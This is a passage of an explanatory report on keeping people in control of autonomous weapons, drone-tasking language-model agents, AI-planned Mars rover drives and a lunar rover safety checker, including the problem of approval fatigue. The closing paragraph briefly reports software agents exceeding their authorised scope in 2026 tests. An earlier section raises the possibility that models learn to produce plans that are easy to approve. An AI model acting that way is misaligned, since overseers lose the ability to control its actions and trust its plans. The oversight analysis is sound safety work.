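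The law of war also requires judgements that are difficult to program. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is protected. A protected target can be hard to recognise, because a soldier who is surrendering, for example, may still be carrying a rifle. These rules do not explicitly require a person to approve each munition, but the people who plan and order an attack remain responsible for complying with them. If software selects targets that the commander could not have predicted, a court may struggle to determine who was at fault.

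Human approval can also slow escalation. If two countries' drones meet over a border and one drone's software wrongly classifies a turn as an attack, the two sides' systems could begin responding to each other before either government knows that fighting has begun. Requiring human approval before the first shot would give officials a chance to talk. This argument is somewhat weaker once a war is under way, but it still applies to targets such as nuclear forces or a neutral country's ships.

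These arguments support different rules for different decisions. Software can steer drones and coordinate their arrival. When civilians may be present, a person should approve each target, and the approval should expire after a short time or if the target leaves the approved area. For defence against incoming missiles, people can give permission in advance, but only for a limited period and with reliable information about friendly aircraft. In *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley warns that the mere illusion of control differs from control that follows human intent.

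### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of experts in Geneva to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by that year, but no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force.

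The group's draft text has called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combines the American emphasis on judgement with the stronger idea of control but, like both, does not require approval for every strike. Many states want to ban weapons that people cannot adequately control, and to regulate the rest. Others, including the United States and Russia, have argued that existing law is sufficient.

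The Geneva group works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. Supporters of a treaty have also turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. More than 150 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons there in late 2025, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against it. The Assembly could start separate treaty negotiations, but a treaty would bind only the states that joined, which might not include those with the largest armed swarms.

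Verification would be difficult even among states that joined. An inspector can count launchers, but the same drone may or may not need an operator's approval for each target, depending on a software setting that its owner can change in seconds. States could keep secure records of each attack that show what the operator saw, when they approved it and whether they could still cancel it. Such records would help investigators afterwards, though a government at war may refuse to share them.

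## Language-model agents that plan missions

An operator who approves a drone's target has to judge what the drone has found. If a language model drafts the mission, the operator also has to judge whether the model interpreted the order correctly. Language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text, can turn an ordinary sentence into a detailed plan. This could save a fire commander from drawing routes on a map during a flood. But each plan may be new, so engineers cannot test them all in advance. A person or a separate program therefore has to check each plan before a machine carries it out.

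### One spoken command and five agents

*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* describes a prototype from researchers at Aalborg University and the University of Southern Denmark that lets an operator direct drones and ground robots in ordinary language. Five software agents, each with its own job, turn a command into instructions. The prototype serves two projects, one on search and rescue and firefighting, the other on monitoring sites such as power plants.

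Suppose the commander in the flooded town says, "Search the eastern tree line with two drones, and bring them home at 18:00." The command is invented, but it combines examples from the paper. It would pass through the agents like this:

1. Coordination: one agent works out what the commander wants and splits the command into parts, such as finding the tree line, choosing the drones and scheduling their return.
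2. Events: another records the return as a task for 18:00 and keeps track of it.
3. Location: another finds the tree line on a digital map, which it combines with the live positions of the drones and rescue workers. It uses mapping tools to calculate distances.
4. Drone tasking: another selects two available drones and prepares a request to move them. The operator previews the request and approves it. A tool then sends the coordinates and the drones' numbers to the flight software, which plans the flight and carries it out.
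5. Summary: the last agent writes a short account of what the system did and where things stand. The system saves this account, so the commander can later say "move them to the nearest safe landing zone" without naming the drones again.

The commander sets the objective, the agents and the flight software plan how to meet it, and the commander can refuse the plan before the drones move. The drones search the tree line only if somebody asks them to, so this is not goal reasoning.

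### What fixed tools can prevent

The agents choose from a set of tools and fill in values such as coordinates, but they do not control the motors. Each tool follows fixed rules that engineers can test.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) gives a good reason to keep such software between a language model and a vehicle. Four leading models each had up to three attempts to steer a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park at low speed. Each model saw camera images and set the car's steering and speed directly. The car could keep moving while the model worked out its next command, so a slow answer could put it off course. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point.

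Fixed tools cannot correct a misunderstanding, though. If there are two rows of trees east of the town and the location agent picks the wrong one, the tools will plan a valid search of the wrong place. The operator has to catch this error in the preview, which should therefore show the search area on a map. A preview that only repeated the words "eastern tree line" would match the command even if the coordinates were wrong.

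The operator must approve every drone movement, but the paper does not specify whether the operator would approve the scheduled 18:00 return when giving the command or at 18:00. Early approval may be out of date by then, because a rescue helicopter could be crossing the route home. But if the drones wait for approval at 18:00 and the operator is busy, they could run out of battery. Returning home should therefore be a fallback that needs no approval, with a separate program to keep the drones clear of other aircraft.

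The saved summaries also need checking. If a summary wrongly records that the drones searched the whole tree line, the coordination agent may rely on that error when it interprets the next command. The flight software's own log would be a better record of where the drones went.

### What emergency crews and plant staff wanted

The researchers worked with security staff at a power plant and with the Danish and Spanish emergency services. The participants wanted drones that could largely sustain themselves and whose behaviour they could follow. They also wanted software that they could limit and overrule, that was easy to learn and that fitted their existing procedures. The paper does not separate the emergency crews' requests from those of the plant staff.

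The researchers expect the two settings to need different kinds of oversight. A fire commander has to confirm actions quickly and know who is responsible for each one. At a power plant, drones may repeat the same inspections for weeks, so a guard starting a shift needs to know what the drones have been doing, why anything unusual happened and which problems remain. Strong alerts could help in both places, but they can also draw an operator's attention to one drone and away from the others.

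This position paper does not include a performance trial. It reports that the prototype has controlled real drones and ground robots in live demonstrations, but not how often the prototype misinterpreted commands, how long approval took or how many bad plans operators caught. The paper therefore shows that the design can work, but not that it is safe enough for a rescue. It recommends measuring operators' situation awareness and trust as well as whether the drones complete their tasks.

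### AI-planned drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA tested a language model's plans on the Perseverance rover, a vehicle it cannot replace. The rover followed routes that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, had planned on Earth for crossing a rocky area at the edge of Jezero Crater.

Human planners normally lay out a rover's route as a series of waypoints, no more than about 100 metres apart. The rover's own navigation software steers around obstacles between them. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe how the model took over the planning:

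1. Engineers gave the model data and lessons from years of driving the rover, along with images from orbit and measurements of the ground's slope.
2. The model identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, then built a path from ten-metre segments.
3. It reviewed its own path, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.
4. Engineers ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including its predicted positions.
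5. They reviewed the route, made small changes and sent it to Mars.

In one change, the rover's drivers split the route through a narrow corridor between sand ripples into shorter segments, because ground-level images that the model had not received showed the ripples more clearly. Sand is a serious hazard for rovers. NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in it in 2009 and never drove again.

JPL says the route was made without input from human planners and that the model used the same images and data as they do. Anthropic's account of the missing ground images and the drivers' changes at least partly contradicts this. The difference matters because the drivers improved the plan using information the model did not have.

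Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. NASA published an orbital image showing the planned and actual routes of the second drive. The two drives were about 1 per cent of the more than 45 kilometres that the rover had covered by October 2026, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Two successful drives are too few to show how often the model would plan a dangerous route, or how often the drivers would notice.

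The conditions also favoured human review. Engineers could finish their checks before the rover moved, as with the go/no-go approval of Starling's satellite manoeuvres. They had a tested simulator, extra images and long experience of planning routes by hand. After sending the commands, they could not have stopped the rover in time, because a signal takes about 20 minutes to arrive.

The engineers estimate that the model could halve the time they spend planning routes. Anthropic adds that operators would spend less time on training. This would save work at first, but Bainbridge's argument suggests it could weaken the safeguard later. Drivers who have rarely planned a route may be slower to see why a narrow gap between sand ripples needs extra care.

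### A lunar robot that checks before it acts

A planner on the Moon may have to work while Earth is out of contact. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) simulated a rover maintaining an uncrewed base near the Moon's south pole. In one mission, a power unit has shut down because one of its modules failed. The inventory lists a spare, but it does not work. The only working modules are in units that are still running, and removing one permanently damages its connector.

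A language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proposes what the rover should do. A separate program then applies one of two rules:

- If the rover can undo the action, it may go ahead unless the program knows that a necessary condition is false. Driving to a shelf to look for a part is an example.
- If the rover cannot undo the action, it must wait until measurements have confirmed every necessary condition.

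The second rule covers two actions in these tests: removing a module from a running unit, and handing over cargo at a stand that locks it in place. Removing a module also requires approval from Earth.

The program marks each condition as true, false or undecided. Neither the model nor the inventory can change these entries. If the model outputs that a cargo stand is empty, the entry stays undecided until a sensor confirms it. For an undecided entry, the program finds the quickest set of measurements that would show whether the condition is true. Reading a label to check what is on a stand takes 5.7 seconds, while getting an answer from Earth takes 308.5 seconds, almost all of it for a flight controller's review.

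The rover therefore has a deadline for asking:

latest time to ask = time when Earth sets − time needed for an answer

If Earth drops below the horizon after 925 seconds, the rover must send its request within 925 − 308.5 = 616.5 seconds. After that, it leaves the module where it is.

### How the lunar planner performed

Huang and colleagues compared this method with a simpler one that allows any action unless a necessary condition is known to be false. The table shows all the runs with the full simulated rover.

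| Result | Confirms conditions before irreversible actions | Acts unless a condition is known to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 58 | 36 |
| Missions completed | 48 | 25 |
| Irreversible actions proposed with a condition still undecided | 23 | 21 |
| Of those, actions carried out | 0 | 21 |
| Of those, hazardous actions | 0 | 8 |

The researchers inserted four of the 23 proposals in the first column to test the program, and the model made the other 19 during normal operation. The eight hazardous actions under the simpler method were six attempts to put cargo on an occupied stand and two removals that Earth later refused.

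The completion rates in the table are not directly comparable because the two methods ran different mixes of missions. On nine missions that each method attempted three times, the safer method completed 25 of 27 runs and the simpler one 24. The median run took about 16.5 minutes with the safer method, roughly three minutes longer than with the simpler one.

The safer method failed to complete ten runs. In three, Earth refused permission, as the researchers had arranged, and in a fourth the model proposed asking for it too late. The rover correctly left the module alone in all four. In five others, the rover dropped an item where it could not pick it up again. In the last, it finished the job but could not obtain the evidence, so the program did not report success.

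Even with no hazardous actions in 58 runs, the true rate could be as high as about one in 20, at 95 per cent confidence. The stronger evidence is a mathematical proof that the program will never allow an irreversible action when a necessary condition is false, whatever the model proposes. The proof assumes that the measurements are correct and that engineers have described every action and its conditions correctly.

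The researchers also ran a simpler simulation with many more trials. No hazardous actions occurred in 21,000 trials with perfect measurements. Hazardous actions occurred in two trials in 1,000 when 5 per cent of measurements were wrong, and in four in 1,000 when 10 per cent were wrong. In the full simulation, only 0.7 per cent of the rover's measurements were wrong. But errors in the simpler simulation were independent, whereas on the Moon a single shadow could cause errors in several cameras at once. The researchers plan to study such shared errors.

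The mission times exclude the language model's response time because the researchers stopped the mission clock during each call to the model. These calls took a median total of 744 seconds per run, so a real rover that needed permission within 616.5 seconds might often miss the deadline. Missing it would not make the rover less safe, because the rover would leave the module in place, but it could leave the base without power.

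The language model's main advantage over conventional software was that it could respond to a complication before anyone on Earth had written a new procedure. Procedures that engineers had written in advance completed none of the seven missions with unexpected complications, while the model and its safety program completed 20 of 21 runs. But once engineers had diagnosed six of those complications, they revised one set of procedures in 39 minutes, and it then completed four of the six missions. They revised the other set in less than four hours, and it completed all six.

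Some of this would carry over to the flooded town, where the action hardest to undo is sending the only boat. But it is harder to confirm with a sensor that a family is in an attic than to read a label. A reversible mistake on the Moon usually wastes a few minutes, but in a flood that delay may kill someone, so the fire service would have to count an action as irreversible if it could cause a fatal delay.

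### When people approve too many plans

The Danish prototype requires operator approval for every drone movement, while the lunar rover requested permission from Earth in only three of its 48 standard runs. If six drones each request approval every two minutes, the commander receives 180 requests an hour, which take the whole hour to answer at 20 seconds each. If only 12 of those decisions need approval, the commander spends four minutes an hour on them.

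People may also check each request less carefully when there are many of them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them. They cite recent research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A commander who does the same could approve a sensible summary without noticing that the coordinates are wrong.

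Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Like the plant operators Bainbridge described, people who hand work to an AI agent lose the skills they need to judge it. They may then approve plans because they find them fluent and easy to read. If developers treat these approvals as a sign of quality and train the next model on them, the model may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

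Like the Danish paper, theirs is a position paper. The loss of attention and skill fits earlier research on automation, but the training loop is a possibility they do not measure. Some of their evidence comes from people who used AI to do their own work, such as writing essays, which is not quite the same as supervising a machine. A commander who regularly plans searches by hand might keep the skills that an essay writer loses.

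Mitchell and colleagues dispute the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions and the user has to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They accept that better displays would help but doubt that these would be enough for someone who is tired or does not know the work.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus cites more encouraging evidence from Anthropic, which found that experienced users of its agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often. These users may be focusing their attention when it is most useful, but the number of interruptions does not show how many mistakes they miss. In the drone experiment with about two dozen targets, people corrected the most mistakes when they had to confirm each label, but each mission lasted only five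 minutes. Neither finding establishes how well a commander would review plans six hours into a flood.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest several remedies, which a fire service could use like this:

- Before the software recommends where to send the boat, the commander marks a choice on the map. This makes it harder to accept the recommendation without thinking.
- The software presents related drone movements together, so that the commander can see whether they make sense as a search.
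- Supervisors stage mistakes, as in the simulator tests, and arrange a break or retraining for anyone who misses them.
- Commanders take turns, and regularly plan a search without the software.

Recording how long each commander spends on an approval could also reveal fatigue. But this is workplace surveillance, and commanders who know about it may just wait longer before approving. A better test is to plant mistakes in some plans and see whether the commander catches them. Having commanders mark their own choice before they see the agent's takes time, so the fire service should require it for the boat but not for every drone. In Coactive Design's terms, the commander needs observability as well as the power to direct the drones.

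### Relaxing approval as agents prove reliable

The Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 people from 13 countries helped to write, bases the need for human approval on an action's risk and reversibility, but lets organisations relax the requirement as agents prove reliable. It also cites Singapore's own guidance, which adds unusual behaviour and user-set limits as reasons to stop and ask a person.

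Like the remedies above, this approach saves the operator's attention for the decisions that need it. But it later conflicts with them, because relaxing approval requirements gives the commander less practice.

The service also has to decide what counts as proof of reliability. A record of 300 approved plans shows only that the commander approved them. Some could have been wrong if the commander had stopped reading them carefully. Someone other than the commander should check a sample of the plans against the drones' logs and what the rescuers found.

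The amount of evidence needed before relaxing human approval should depend on the harm a mistake could do. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one search route in 100 is bad, the service would need about 300 good routes in a row. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one boat decision in 1,000 is bad, it would need about 3,000 good decisions in a row, which would take a century for a service that sends a boat 30 times a year. The service could relax approval for routine search routes fairly soon, but would have to keep approval for sending the boat or rely on very realistic simulations.

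A good record also applies only to the system that was tested. A new language model, a different map or a much larger fleet could introduce mistakes that the old tests did not cover, so the service should require approval again until it has tested the changed system. In 2026, large groups of software agents exceeded their authorised scope during tests, which is a reason to keep the operating limits and the stop command outside the agents' control, however good their record is.
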